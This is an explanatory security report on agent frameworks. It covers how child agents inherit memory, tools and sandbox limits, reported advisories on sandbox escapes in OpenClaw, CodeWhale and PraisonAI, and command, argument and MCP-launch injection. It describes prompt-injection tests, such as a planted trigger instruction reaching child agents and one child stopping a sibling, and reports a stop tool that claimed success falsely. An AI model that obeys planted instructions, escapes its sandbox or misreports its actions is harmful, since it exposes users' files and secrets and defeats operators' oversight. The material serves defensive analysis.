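Unlike attenuation, the resource rule compares a child's access with what its role requires. A child created to tell jokes can have its parent's shell without breaking attenuation, but that access breaks the resource rule unless telling jokes requires a shell. The resource rule can therefore come closer to least privilege.

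The researchers describe four weaknesses. The first three each break one of the rules, and the fourth extends the memory rule to what happens after a child starts. They demonstrated all four on OpenClaw and compared the other two frameworks with it:

| Weakness | OpenClaw | Hermes Agent and Agent Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Child receives all of the parent's memory | Shown in a test | No, the parent selects what to pass on |
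| Nothing ties a child's tools to its role | Shown in a test | Yes, but harder to exploit |
| One child can stop another | Shown in a test | Does not apply |
| Parent and child do not learn of each other's changes | Shown in a test | Yes, within a task |

For the memory test, they told the main agent to read out a file whenever a message contained the word "popcorn". They then asked it to create a child to tell jokes about history, and did not mention the file. When the child received a message containing "popcorn", it read out the file. If every new child receives a full copy of its parent's memory, an attacker's instruction in the main agent's memory would likewise reach all of its descendants.

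In the resource test, a child whose first task was unrelated to running commands ran a planted program and set it to start at every login. OpenClaw did not block this or ask for approval. The researchers had turned on command-line access, which was off by default, and gave the child its instructions directly. According to OpenClaw's May 2026 documentation, which supports their main point, children receive every tool except those for managing sessions and the system, unless the operator sets a narrower list.

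They also tested a version that predates OpenClaw's default sandbox. They call it "Version 3.13", presumably 2026.3.13 in OpenClaw's date-based numbering. According to *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026), OpenClaw has run commands in a sandbox by default since versions 2026.3.31 and 2026.4.1, if the software needed for the sandbox is available. With that sandbox, the planted program might not have been able to register itself on the user's machine.

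Cai and colleagues attribute the better results of Hermes and Agent Zero mainly to missing features, not deliberate security design. But *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven systems, describes Hermes as using containment: it limits a child to toolsets its parent also has and, by default, prevents the child from delegating further. Both findings can be correct, because these limits keep a child within its parent's authority without tying its tools to its role.

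### Stopping a sibling and working from old information

For the termination test, the main agent created two children that reported the price of Bitcoin. The researchers told one child to stop the other, and it did, although it was neither the other child's parent nor the main agent. They attribute this to the child's reasoning rather than to a separate tool call. But a model can act only through tool calls, so some call must have stopped the other child, and fixing the problem requires knowing which one. According to OpenClaw's May documentation, the tool for managing children lets an agent control only its own children. The March version may have lacked this limit, or the child may have used another tool.

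Even an agent with permission to stop another process may fail to do so. Li and colleagues found that Claude Code's tool for stopping background tasks reported success while the process kept running. Codex stopped the correct process, and Gemini CLI had no tool for stopping one. A user who sees a suspicious task reported as stopped may need to check that its process has ended.

The test of outdated information used a shared file containing the word "SAFE". The main agent read the file and recorded that it was safe, while a child changed its contents to "COMPROMISED". The main agent's record stayed the same. This could happen between any two programs that share a file, so it is weak evidence about inheritance. The test did not cover a more specific danger in the researchers' model, in which a user removes a hostile instruction from the parent's memory but a running child keeps its copy.

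Cai and colleagues repeated their tests with models from five more companies: MiniMax M2.5, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3.5-Plus, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.2-Codex. The main results held for all five, which the researchers take as evidence that the weaknesses lie in the framework. This is convincing for the missing checks, since changing the model does not add a check to OpenClaw. But the researchers give no success rates, and a missing check matters only if the model follows the hostile instruction, which newer models might refuse more often.

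### Whether an OpenClaw child receives the parent's conversation

Cai and colleagues conclude that an OpenClaw child receives its parent's full context, including the chat history. According to OpenClaw's documentation from late May 2026, which has no version number, a child starts with a clean conversation by default unless it is tied to a chat thread. In May, Discord was the only chat service that supported such children. OpenClaw may have changed between March and May, but the two accounts could also be compatible.

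The researchers ran their tests through Discord and sent messages directly to a child with a lasting session, which fits the exception. If the joke-telling child was tied to a thread, the test shows only what that kind of child receives. Giving it a full copy might not break the memory rule, which allows one if that is the child's memory mode, but it would still be a risky default for a child that only has to tell jokes.

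The "popcorn" instruction could also have reached the child through a file. Cai and colleagues note that OpenClaw's model decides whether to keep information in the conversation or save it to a file, and that children receive some of the files in the agent's workspace. If the main agent had saved the instruction in `AGENTS.md`, the child could have followed it without seeing the conversation.

*ZoneClaw* (2026) separates the two routes by planting an instruction in one OpenClaw session, saving the resulting workspace files, and starting a new OpenClaw process in a fresh container with those files but no conversation history. Any influence from the first session must therefore come through the files. The same test could show how the "popcorn" instruction reached the child.

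In version 2026.5.24-beta.2, OpenClaw (2026) reduced the files a child agent receives at the start to `AGENTS.md` and `TOOLS.md` by default. This keeps the user's personal details from children that don't need them, but leaves the route through `AGENTS.md` open.

### A registry for what each child may do

Cai and colleagues propose an Agent Capability Registry, a central record of what each agent may do, to fix the tool and termination weaknesses. When a parent creates a child, it registers the tools and powers that belong to the child's role, and it cannot grant any that it lacks. Code outside the model checks each of the child's calls against the record and blocks anything not listed. Permission to stop agents covers only specified targets, so one of the Bitcoin children could not have stopped the other.

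Nobody can change a child's entry after registration, so a misled agent can't persuade anyone to expand its access that way. This also prevents Ana from reducing a running child's access, so she would have to stop the child and start another. The registry might not restrict a misled parent, because the parent may be able to choose a role with more access than the job needs.

The researchers suggest dividing the parent's memory into labelled parts and giving a child only those its role is cleared to see. A shared log would record later corrections, and a child would check it before relying on anything it had inherited. The researchers describe how these measures would have stopped their own attacks but report no tests of the measures.

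The labels in their example rank information by sensitivity, from "public" to "privileged". This would help keep Ana's private messages from a child that reads web pages. But an attacker's instruction may come from a public web page, and if the harness labels it "public", every child is cleared to receive it. To keep such instructions out, the labels would also have to record whether the text came from a source Ana trusts.

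## Reported vulnerabilities in the creation of child agents

A security advisory is a software project's public notice of a flaw, and it usually names the version that fixes it. In 2026 OpenClaw published several advisories about how it creates child agents. Each one describes a restriction the developers meant a child to have, how the child could escape it, and what they changed.

Most of the examples come from OpenClaw, partly because so many people were examining it. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) counts 470 advisories filed against it between 31 January and 15 April. The project had gained more than 100,000 GitHub stars within weeks of going viral, and it did not yet have a mature process for handling reports. The vendor of a closed product with the same flaws might have published nothing, so the number of advisories does not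 show that OpenClaw is less safe than its competitors.

The study also can't show how common child-agent flaws are. It lists only one of the 470 advisories under communication between agents, but at least four about creating or controlling child agents were published in the same period. The study classifies flaws by the component in which they occur, so the others are presumably under headings such as tools or containers.

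Five advisories concern flaws that occur when a child agent starts. Identifiers beginning with CVE come from an international catalogue of known flaws, and those beginning with GHSA come from GitHub.

| Advisory | Field involved | What the child escaped or learned | Affected versions | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-32048 | `agentId` | Escaped the sandbox | Up to 2026.2.26 | 2026.3.1 |
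| GHSA-474h-prjg-mmw3 | `runtime` | Escaped the sandbox | Up to 2026.3.1 | 2026.3.2 |
| CVE-2026-27646 | None (a typed command) | Escaped the sandbox | Up to 2026.3.2 | 2026.3.7 |
| CVE-2026-44997 | `runtime` | Escaped limits on delegation and control | Up to 2026.4.21 | 2026.4.22 |
| GHSA-6c4r-g249-wv3c | None named | Learned the real location of the parent's folder | Before 2026.4.26 | 2026.4.26 |

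### A sandboxed agent could start an unsandboxed child

Suppose Ana runs two OpenClaw agents. Her `reader` opens unfamiliar web pages inside a sandbox, and her `builder` compiles her projects with the sandbox off. She allows `reader` to create children under `builder`'s identity so that it can pass work on. According to GCVE's *OpenClaw's sandboxed sessions_spawn now enforces sandbox inheritance for cross-agent spawns* (2026), a database copy of OpenClaw's advisory on CVE-2026-32048, a sandboxed session could start a child under another agent's identity with no sandbox. An attacker could therefore use a web page to mislead `reader` into starting a `builder` child that runs commands directly on Ana's computer.

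OpenClaw had applied `builder`'s configuration correctly, but it had no rule comparing the child with its parent. The refusal mentioned in earlier sections dates from version 2026.3.1, when OpenClaw began working out the settings the child would run with and comparing them with the parent's.

OpenClaw could instead have forced the `builder` child into a sandbox, but the child might then have been unable to do its job. The flaw affected only operators who ran agents with different sandbox settings and let one agent create children under another.

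### The same check was missing for outside programs

A day after publishing that advisory, OpenClaw published another, GHSA-474h-prjg-mmw3, about the `runtime` field, which sets whether the child is an ordinary child agent or an ACP program. According to PT Security's *PT-2026-25423 · Npm · Openclaw* (2026), OpenClaw enforced sandbox inheritance when `runtime` was `subagent` but had no equivalent check when it was `acp`. ACP programs run on the host computer, outside OpenClaw's sandbox, so the field also determined whether the child was sandboxed.

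Version 2026.3.2 refuses every ACP child that a sandboxed session requests. It also refuses calls that combine `runtime: "acp"` with `sandbox: "require"`, because OpenClaw cannot provide the required sandbox. The developers also stopped advertising ACP in the instructions for sandboxed models, which prevents some failed calls but does not provide the protection that the refusal does.

The check was still missing from `/acp spawn`, a command that users type in a chat to start an ACP program. According to GCVE's *Sandboxed /acp spawn requests could initialize host ACP sessions* (2026), an authorised person in a sandboxed chat could use it to start a program on the host if the operator had enabled ACP and a suitable program was available. The sandbox failed in the same way, although the model did not write any field in this case. In version 2026.3.7, the developers moved the rule into a shared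 function that both the spawn tool and the typed command use before anything starts. They also added a test that sends a sandboxed request through the command and checks that it is refused.

### Limits that ACP children did not inherit

The shared function checked only for a sandbox, but ACP children could also escape an operator's limits on depth, number of children and permitted agents, as the section on inheritance described. GCVE's *OpenClaw's ACP child sessions inherit subagent security envelope constraints* (2026) adds a fourth limit, control scope, which restricts the other sessions an agent may manage. Its title describes the behaviour after the fix, which readers could mistake for the flaw.

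OpenClaw had been refusing ACP children to sandboxed agents since March, so in the versions between that repair and 2026.4.22, the flaw mainly affected restricted agents that ran outside a sandbox. OpenClaw now works out the child's limits when it creates the child, and enforces the caps on depth and active children. It stores the limits with the child's session so that the harness can apply them to any spawn calls the child may make later. Refusing ACP to the restricted agents as well would have been simple, but it would have removed a feature they were allowed to use.

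### A folder's real location in the child's prompt

GitLab's *Sandboxed session spawn could expose the real workspace path to child prompts* (2026) reports that when a sandboxed parent started a child, OpenClaw could include the location of the parent's folder on the host computer in the child's prompt. A path such as `/home/ana/clients/acme` does not let the child open anything, but it reveals Ana's user name and one of her clients. It would also help an attacker who later found a way out of the sandbox.

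The harness itself passed the path on, and the advisory does not name a field that the model had to fill in. Miggo's *GHSA-6c4r-g249-wv3c*, a fuller copy of the advisory, adds that the child might also learn "related memory context". According to this copy, the practical effect depends on the configuration and on whether less trusted input can reach this feature. OpenClaw fixed the flaw in version 2026.4.26 and advised operators who had not yet upgraded to avoid starting child agents from sensitive sandboxed folders.

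### Why the same rule went missing more than once

Except for the leaked path, these flaws arose because OpenClaw applied a rule to one way of creating a child but not to another. It began checking ordinary children before ACP children, and the spawn tool before the typed command. It also enforced depth limits on ordinary children but not on ACP children.

Two of the fields involved, `agentId` and `runtime`, each selected a set of permissions, although they appear to choose only who should do the work. A reviewer who read only the `sandbox` field would have missed this. According to the current documentation, that field can only be used to request more confinement, but this offers no protection if another field can select an unconfined child.

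Suwansathit and colleagues found the same pattern across OpenClaw, where different parts of the code each handled trust separately. In the code that connects OpenClaw to messaging services, for example, 13 of the 35 advisories issued by February described a check that identified people by a display name or username, which can change, instead of a permanent account number. Developers working on different services had made this mistake independently. The researchers argue that a single shared identity check would have prevented all 13. This is plausible, but the ACP limits show that a shared check is not enough on its own, because it enforces only the rules written into it.

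A similar mistake let one child control another. According to OSV's *Leaf subagents could steer sibling sessions across sandbox boundaries* (2026), sandboxed children at the end of a delegation chain still had the tool for managing children. OpenClaw judged their requests by what their parent was allowed to control, so a child could redirect a sibling that had broader tools and get it to use them. Version 2026.3.11 removes the tool from such children by default and limits every agent to managing its own descendants.

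Cai and colleagues likely used version 2026.3.13, which already included this repair, when they had one child stop another in their test. If so, the child probably used a different tool, or the repair was incomplete.

The same release fixed a flaw in `session_status`, a tool for inspecting sessions. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-32918 Detail*, a sandboxed child could supply the key of its parent's or sibling's session and read or change that session's data, including its saved choice of language model. OpenClaw's documentation describes a session key as a way to route a request, which does not prove that the sender may use the session. The flaw made the harness a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler.

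### An unsafe default in CodeWhale

CodeWhale, a command-line coding agent, had a flaw in `task_create`, a tool that starts child agents that can outlast the current conversation. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-45374 Detail* (2026), before version 0.8.26 these children had a shell and approved their own actions by default. The user had to approve the `task_create` call, but saw only a harmless-looking description of the work. The child could then run any command without asking again.

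This is an example of resetting a child's settings to an unsafe default. An attacker would not need to control an authority-bearing field, because leaving the settings alone gave the child the most access. PT Security's *PT-2026-41186 · Hmbown+1 · Codewhale+1* (2026) lists the flaw as critical, scoring it 9.6 out of 10. Flaws have also been reported in PraisonAI, but they concern launching processes.

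### Four ratings of the same flaw

Most advisories carry a score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). An assessor answers fixed questions about how hard the attack is and how much harm it does, and a formula turns the answers into the score. Versions 3.1 and 4.0 are both in use, and their scores are not directly comparable.

Ratings of CVE-2026-32048, the flaw that let Ana's `reader` start an unsandboxed `builder`, range from low to critical. PT Security's *PT-2026-25127 · Npm · Openclaw* (2026) gives the score from OpenClaw's advisory. GCVE's *Sandbox Escape via Cross-Agent sessions_spawn* (2026) lists the scores from VulnCheck, the security company that issued the CVE number, and from the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD). Cybersecurity Help's *Improper privilege management in OpenClaw* (2026) gives a fourth rating.

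| Assessor | Rating | Difficulty of the attack | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw's advisory | 6.9, moderate (CVSS 4.0) | Easy, no account needed | Limited tampering, no loss of secrets |
| VulnCheck | 7.7, high (CVSS 4.0), and 7.5, high (CVSS 3.1) | Hard, basic account needed | High for secrecy, tampering and availability |
| NVD | 9.9, critical (CVSS 3.1) | Easy, basic account needed | As VulnCheck, and reaches beyond the flawed component |
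| Cybersecurity Help | Low | Easy under certain conditions, basic account needed | High for secrecy and tampering, none for availability |

Under CVSS 3.1, VulnCheck and NVD disagree only on how difficult the attack is and whether its harm extends beyond the component with the flaw (scope). VulnCheck rates the attack "hard" and the harm as confined to that component, which gives a score of 7.5. Changing the difficulty to "easy" raises the score to 8.8, and changing the scope as well raises it to NVD's 9.9. NVD's answer on scope seems better, because a sandbox is meant to protect the rest of the computer and this flaw let a child agent run outside it. VulnCheck's "hard" rating is also understandable, because the attack works only if the operator has allowed an unsandboxed agent as a child.

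OpenClaw's advisory differs from the others mainly in how it rates harm. It rates the immediate result, a child with weaker confinement, while VulnCheck and NVD seem to include what that child could do next. The advisory isn't consistently lenient, since its rating is based on the attacker needing no account. Cybersecurity Help's "low" rating is harder to reconcile with the serious harm it lists, but it also recorded that no public exploit existed and gave the flaw the lowest level of urgency.

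The conditions under which this flaw applies are more useful to an operator than any of the scores. It would not have affected Ana if she had only one agent or had never allowed `reader` to start `builder`, but with the setup described above, she would have had good reason to upgrade the same day.

A high score is also not evidence that anyone has carried out an attack. In March, the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no known exploitation of this flaw. By May, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System put the chance of exploitation over the next 30 days at 0.019%. Both findings are reassuring, but outsiders might find it hard to detect an attack in which hostile text misled a private assistant.

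Scores for the ACP flaws also vary. The failure to pass on delegation limits scores 5.3 in PT Security's *PT-2026-41222 · Npm · Openclaw* (2026) but 2.3 in VulnCheck's record in OSV. Separate scores can also hide what an attacker could do by combining flaws. Suwansathit and colleagues combined three OpenClaw flaws, each rated moderate or high, into a complete route from a model's tool call to running code on the host without logging in.

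### Which behaviour OpenClaw counts as a vulnerability

OpenClaw's *Security trust model* assumes that each gateway, the central program that receives messages and runs agents, serves one operator or a team whose members trust each other. Everyone who can message an agent that has tools shares that agent's authority. People who don't trust each other need separate gateways, preferably under separate operating-system users or on separate computers.

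By default, OpenClaw runs commands on the host without approval prompts, which it describes as intentional. Its documentation also lists the sandbox as off by default. This contradicts the guide for non-technical users cited in the section on audits, which reported that the sandbox was on by default from spring 2026. If the documentation is right, the sandbox flaws described here affected only operators who had turned the sandbox on.

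Under the trusted-operator model, OpenClaw closes reports of prompt injection without action unless the attack also gets past a policy, a login or a sandbox. For example, it is a known risk of using the product that a prompt injection in a web page could make Ana's unsandboxed agent delete her files, but it is a vulnerability if the injection makes her sandboxed `reader` start an unsandboxed child, because the child crosses a boundary the software was supposed to enforce.

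The trust covers people but not the language model. OpenClaw tells operators to "assume the model can be manipulated", and it has issued advisories about models changing trusted configuration. OSV's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes* describes a guard that relied on a hand-written list of protected settings, which was not updated as fast as OpenClaw gained new settings. OSV's *GHSA-7jm2-g593-4qrc* includes the sandbox policy among the settings that a misled model could change permanently if it had the owner's configuration tool. Version 2026.4.20 protected more of these settings. A flaw like this can undermine the spawn check, which does not apply if the configuration no longer requires the parent to have a sandbox.

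Before version 2026.3.11, an operator with write permission could work outside the configured folder by supplying the fields `spawnedBy` and `workspaceDir` in a request to the gateway. GCVE lists this as a high-severity flaw, even though only a logged-in operator could exploit it.

The best argument for the model is that maintainers need a test they can apply to code. No patch can make a language model immune to hostile text. If every successful injection counted as a vulnerability, each agent product would have an endless list, and a missing sandbox check could be overlooked. OpenClaw received hundreds of reports in under three months, so it had to decide which needed a repair. The model's advice to users is also sound, because separate operating-system users and computers are stronger boundaries than rules inside a shared program.

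One objection to this position is that the author of a hostile web page is neither the operator nor anyone the operator chose to trust. The page does Ana the same harm whether it reaches an agent that never had a sandbox or one that escaped its sandbox, yet only the escape counts as a vulnerability. A product whose developers promise fewer restrictions can therefore have fewer vulnerabilities without being safer. OpenClaw also has separate tool settings for each person in a group chat, which may encourage operators to rely on separation that the trust model doesn't guarantee.

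OpenClaw may add to the confusion by stating on its security programme page that "Nothing is out of scope" and listing prompt injection among the real risks. This is compatible with closing some attack reports without action if the programme covers every component but not every kind of finding. But someone who read only that page would probably expect OpenClaw to fix those attacks.

Whether unapproved shell access counts as a vulnerability can depend on what a product's developers have promised. CodeWhale's flaw let child agents use a shell without approval, much as OpenClaw's agents can by default. It counted as a critical vulnerability in CodeWhale because the user had approved something that looked harmless, whereas OpenClaw's developers document the behaviour and expect the operator to accept it. The trusted-operator model is a reasonable way to decide which reports need a patch, but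 an operator choosing between products should compare their default settings before comparing vulnerability lists.

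## Reported vulnerabilities in the launching of processes

An ordinary process has no agent type or role to limit it. To start one, the harness gives the operating system a program, a list of arguments, a set of environment variables and a working directory. For Ana's tests, these might be:

```
program            /usr/bin/pytest
arguments          ["tests/dates"]
environment        {"TZ": "UTC"}
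working directory  /home/ana/calendar
```

A model that can write any of the four may be able to choose what code runs. Several clear examples come from 2026 advisories about PraisonAI, the Python toolkit whose spawn function gave its caller so much freedom:

| Advisory | Flaw | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-34955 | A "sandbox" only compared commands with a list of forbidden names and patterns | 4.5.97 |
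| CVE-2026-40088 | Text written by the model reached a shell | 4.5.121 |
| CVE-2026-56075 | The interface ignored the administrator's approval setting | 4.5.128 |
| CVE-2026-41497 | After an incomplete repair, any program could still start as an MCP server | 4.6.9 |

### Text for a shell and a list for a program

A shell such as Bash reads a line of text and gives some characters a special meaning. A space separates two words, and other characters join commands together or insert the output of one command into another. If a harness builds such a line from a value the model wrote, part of that value can become a command. An honest file name is enough to show this. Suppose a tool counts the lines in a file, and the model names the file `dates & times.txt`:

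```
Text for a shell:      wc -l dates & times.txt
List for a program:    ["wc", "-l", "dates & times.txt"]
```

The shell ends the first command at the `&`. It counts the lines of a file called `dates`, then tries to run a program called `times.txt`. With the list, the harness starts `wc` directly and passes the whole file name as one argument. No shell reads the name, so the `&` is just a character. (On Windows the separation is weaker, because a program receives its arguments as one line of text and splits them up itself.)

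PraisonAI's `execute_command` tool passed its text to a shell unless the caller turned this off, according to Corgea's *PraisonAI Vulnerable to OS Command Injection*, a copy of the advisory on CVE-2026-40088. In the advisory's example of a model's tool call, `shell` is a parameter next to `command`, so the model would also decide whether a shell interprets its command. Commands in workflow files and agent configuration files also reached a shell, and an attacker could change those files by contributing to a shared project. MITRE's *CVE-2026-40088* (2026) lists 4.5.121 as the first fixed version.

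The advisory recommends turning the shell off by default, passing arguments as a list, rejecting special characters and permitting only trusted commands. An argument list helps most when a developer has chosen the program and the model fills in one value, as in the line-counting tool. But `execute_command` let the model write the whole command, so an attacker who controlled the call could name a harmful program. For such a tool, a sandbox or a short list of permitted programs matters more than whether the command is passed as text or as a list.

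Some developers keep the shell and try to escape special characters (mark them as ordinary text), which is easy to get wrong. PraisonAI's `run_python` function placed Python code inside a shell command. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-34937* (2026), it escaped backslashes and double quotes but missed two notations that make a shell run an embedded command, so the shell ran any such command before Python started. Passing the code as one item in a list would have made escaping unnecessary.

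### Filters that read the command

PraisonAI also offered a `SubprocessSandbox` class with basic, strict and network-isolated modes. Averlon's *CVE-2026-34955* reports that all three passed the command to a shell and checked it only by matching its text against forbidden patterns. The source code in Corgea's *PraisonAI Has Sandbox Escape via shell=True and Bypassable Blocklist in SubprocessSandbox* shows one such check, which compared the program name at the start of the command with a list of blocked names. The list left out the shells `sh` and `bash`, which can run any other program.

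Adding those two names would not have made this mode a sandbox, because a filter that reads commands, unlike a boundary around the network itself, cannot stop an unlisted program from opening a connection.

Newer filters analyse commands in more detail. Hermes Agent applies users' deny rules to each command in a chain, including commands inside nested shells, and skips launchers such as `sudo` and `timeout` to find the program that will run. It also distinguishes a command from a quoted sentence that mentions one. But Nous Research warns that the rules are "not a complete shell interpreter" and do not follow variables, renamed programs or scripts. Adversa AI's *GuardFall* traces continuing failures in open-source agents to the same gap between the text a filter inspects and the command the shell runs after rewriting it.

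PraisonAI administrators can use `PRAISON_APPROVAL_MODE` to require a person to approve each command, but the graphical interface ignored this setting in versions before 4.5.128. According to Rapid7, the interface code fixed the approval mode at `auto`, so anyone who could log in could ask the agent to run any shell command without approval. The interface was also still passing commands to a shell, so the repair in 4.5.121 apparently did not cover every route by which the interface ran commands.

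### Allowed programs that run other programs

*Prompt injection to RCE in AI agents* (2025), by the security company Trail of Bits, showed that a harness can be vulnerable even if it uses no shell and permits only a few familiar programs. RCE stands for remote code execution, in which an attacker runs code on someone else's computer. The company tested three popular agents, which it could not name because their developers had not finished handling the reports. In each one, a single prompt was enough to run code without the required human approval.

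All three attacks used argument injection, in which an attacker supplies an option that the developer did not expect. The first agent could freely run a project's tests, but the testing program had an option for running them through another program. The second agent blocked well-known dangerous options but not less familiar ones in two other programs. One of these could write a file, and the other could run it. The third agent had a dedicated search tool, in which the harness chose the program and the model supplied only the text to search for. If that text looked like an option, the search program treated it as one.

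The same mistake can happen harmlessly. Suppose the model wants to find the text `-v` in a file of notes:

```
Without a separator:   ["grep", "-v", "notes.txt"]
With a separator:      ["grep", "--", "-v", "notes.txt"]
```

In the search program `grep`, the `-v` option selects lines that do *not* match. With the first list, `grep` therefore takes `notes.txt` as the text to look for and has no file to search. The separator `--` marks the end of the options, so the second list works as intended.

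A separator works only in programs that recognise it, and only for values that should never be options. If the model has a good reason to choose options, the harness must know what each option does, and some programs have hundreds. Trail of Bits therefore recommends a sandbox as the main protection and dedicated tools with separators as the second-best choice. It calls a list of "safe" commands without a sandbox "fundamentally flawed".

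Since then, researchers have found the same weakness in other products, often in the code that starts MCP servers. Flowise, a platform for building agents, permitted only certain programs and removed special characters. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* reports that researchers bypassed these restrictions in one step with an option of `npx`, an allowed program that downloads and runs JavaScript packages. It also reports a similar flaw in Upsonic, an agent framework. Better models have not removed the danger. In mid-2026, the AI Now Institute described prompt injections that led to code execution in Claude Code and Codex CLI with models including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

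### Environment variables in both directions

Environment variables can carry secrets out to a new process, and they can also carry in values that change how a trusted program behaves.

Instead of letting an MCP server inherit the harness's whole environment, Hermes passes on only `PATH`, `HOME`, `USER`, `LANG`, `LC_ALL`, `TERM`, `SHELL`, `TMPDIR`, variables whose names begin with `XDG_`, and any that the user has configured for that server. A GitHub server can therefore have Ana's GitHub token without also receiving the key for her language model. Hermes treats other processes differently:

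| Process | What Hermes withholds by default |
|---|---|
| MCP server | Everything except the variables above |
| Script run with `execute_code` | Variables with words such as `KEY`, `TOKEN` or `SECRET` in their names, and all others without an approved prefix |
| Shell command on the user's computer | A list of Hermes's own keys and tokens |
| Shell command in a Docker container | All of the computer's variables |

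Giving a new process only a short list of environment variables is safer than giving it all but a short list. If Ana keeps a database password in a variable called `CALENDAR_DB`, an MCP server will not receive it, but a shell command on her computer apparently will, because the variable is not one of Hermes's own.

Skills, which are packages of instructions that an agent can load, are also an exception. A skill can declare the variables it needs, and Hermes automatically passes them to commands and scripts, even inside containers. The skill's author therefore helps decide which secrets the model's commands can read. Hermes blocks its own keys from being passed on this way, and the exception does not apply to MCP servers.

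An unsandboxed MCP server can read a key stored in a file in Ana's home folder even when its environment variables are filtered. A container protects the computer's files, but Nous Research warns that code inside it can read a token the operator has passed in and send it elsewhere.

When a model can set environment variables, the most familiar risk is `PATH`, the list of folders in which the system looks for programs. If a harness starts `python` by name with a `PATH` that the model wrote, it may start a different file called `python`. An allowlist that checks only the name would approve it. Other variables make a program load additional code when it starts, or change which service it contacts. Hermes asks for approval when a command on the user's computer sets `DOCKER_HOST`, because this variable can make the same `docker` program, with the same arguments, act on another machine.

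The official MCP software development kits (SDKs) also let configured variables replace the default ones. Code quoted by Cantina, a security company, shows that the Python and TypeScript versions start with a default environment and then add the configured values, overwriting any defaults with the same name. Anyone who can write the `env` setting can therefore replace the default `PATH`. A harness could safely let a model set the time zone, but it should permit that variable by name instead of accepting a whole environment.

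### The working directory

The working directory can determine which code a fixed command runs. In OX Security's example of correct use, a developer starts `python` with the argument `myapp.py`. Python looks for that file in the working directory, so a model that can choose the directory can make Python run a different `myapp.py`. A full path to the script prevents this, but some programs also load code or settings from the directory they start in. For example, `pytest` runs a `conftest.py` file if it finds one among the tests.

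The shell can also treat the folder's name as a command. Some harnesses change folders by writing the folder's name into the shell text before the command. A special character in the name then has the same effect as the `&` in the earlier example. Hermes checks working directories against an allowlist to prevent this.

In the PraisonAI code behind CVE-2026-40088, a workflow step could supply the command, the working directory and part of the environment. The advisory's recommendations cover only the command, so a developer who followed them exactly could still have let an untrusted workflow choose which `myapp.py` to run.

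### Stored settings that start an MCP server

MCP servers often run as local processes and exchange messages with the agent through their standard input and output, an arrangement called stdio. The agent product stores the launch settings and uses them whenever it needs the server:

```json
{
  "calendar": {
    "command": "python",
    "args": ["/home/ana/tools/calendar_server.py"]
  }
}
```

The official TypeScript SDK passes the arguments as a list and explicitly turns the shell off. This avoids the problem with special characters, but `command` can still name any program. The SDK also has to start the program before it can check whether the program is an MCP server. OX Security found that if the program is not an MCP server, the SDK returns an error only after the program has run.

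PraisonAI took this setting from a command-line option, `--mcp`. According to Averlon's *CVE-2026-34935*, versions from 4.5.15 split the option's text into a list and ran it as a command without any check, until a fix in 4.5.69. Averlon's *CVE-2026-41497* reports that even after this fix, PraisonAI still checked neither the program nor its arguments, so a shell or a Python interpreter could start as an "MCP server" until version 4.6.9. Both flaws score 9.8 out of 10. That score makes more sense if a web form or another program fills in the option. It seems high if a user types the option, since that user could run any program anyway.

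OSV's *PYSEC-2026-473* (2026) suggests permitting only a few programs, such as `npx`, `uvx`, `node` and `python`, and rejecting arguments that contain code or special characters. The Flowise case shows why the check on arguments is essential. Even with both checks, the list of permitted programs hardly limits what code runs, because all four of these programs are designed to run code from somewhere else, either a script on the computer or a package from the internet.

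The settings can be dangerous even if no tool call contains them. In Windsurf, a code editor with a built-in agent, the agent could write to the file that stored the MCP settings. OX Security's researchers used hostile web content to make the agent add a new server, which Windsurf then started without asking the user. They call this a "zero-click" attack, although their account begins with the user copying a prompt from the attacker's website. Cursor, a similar editor, had a related flaw, and its developers responded by requiring approval before the agent can write to such files.

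Letta, a platform for building agents, offered users only remote MCP servers in its interface, but its backend still accepted settings for a local one. By altering a request from a logged-in account, OX Security ran a command on Letta's production system. LangFlow, another platform, did offer local servers and required no login. OX Security found more than 915 copies of LangFlow that were publicly accessible on the internet.

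### AutoJack

AutoGen Studio, a tool for building and testing groups of agents, could accept launch settings from a web page. Microsoft (2026), which develops the tool, described an attack it named AutoJack, in which a hostile page could start a program on a developer's computer once an agent running there opened the page. A script in the page sent the settings directly to AutoGen Studio. The model never wrote them, so a check on its tool calls would not have detected them.

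The attack combined three weaknesses. AutoGen Studio trusted connections that appeared to come from the same computer, which according to Microsoft included connections from the agent's browser because it was running there. AutoGen Studio also skipped the login check for MCP connections, even if the operator had turned logins on. Finally, it started any program named in the web address used to make the connection, with the arguments given there.

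The maintainers' fix stores the launch settings on the server under a one-time identifier and rejects any connection with an unknown identifier. It also applies the normal login check to MCP connections, which helps only if the operator has turned on logins. In describing the fix, Microsoft mentions no limit on which programs the stored settings can name. It separately advises developers to allow only approved programs as MCP servers.

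Microsoft said that the vulnerable code never appeared in a release on PyPI, the main public source of Python packages, and that it had inspected the stable version to confirm this. But The Hacker News (2026) found the code in two pre-release builds on PyPI, 0.4.3.dev1 and 0.4.3.dev2. Python's installer skips pre-releases by default, so probably few people were exposed. PyPI had no repaired package in June, so those people had to install the corrected code from source. Microsoft reported no real attacks.

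### Whether launching any configured command is a flaw

OX Security considers the way MCP starts local servers a critical vulnerability in the official SDKs. It reports that Anthropic, which created MCP, called the behaviour "expected", declined to change it, and held developers responsible for checking the input. The MCP project takes a similar view in its *Security Policy*, which states that a client that starts a local server already controls that process, and that a malicious server can already run code because the client started it. The policy describes several such behaviours as intentional and notes that the "stdio transport is not a sandbox". Cantina quotes meeting notes from March 2026 in which maintainers wrote "STDIO = arbitrary local binary execution."

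Anthropic has the better argument about the SDKs themselves. A function that starts a local program must accept a program's name, and it cannot check whether a product took that name from its administrator or from a stranger. OX Security argues that an allowlist in the SDKs would protect every product built on them at once. But the list would have to include `python` and `node`, which many companies use to run their own servers, and both can run any script. OX Security's success against Flowise shows that such a list may achieve little.

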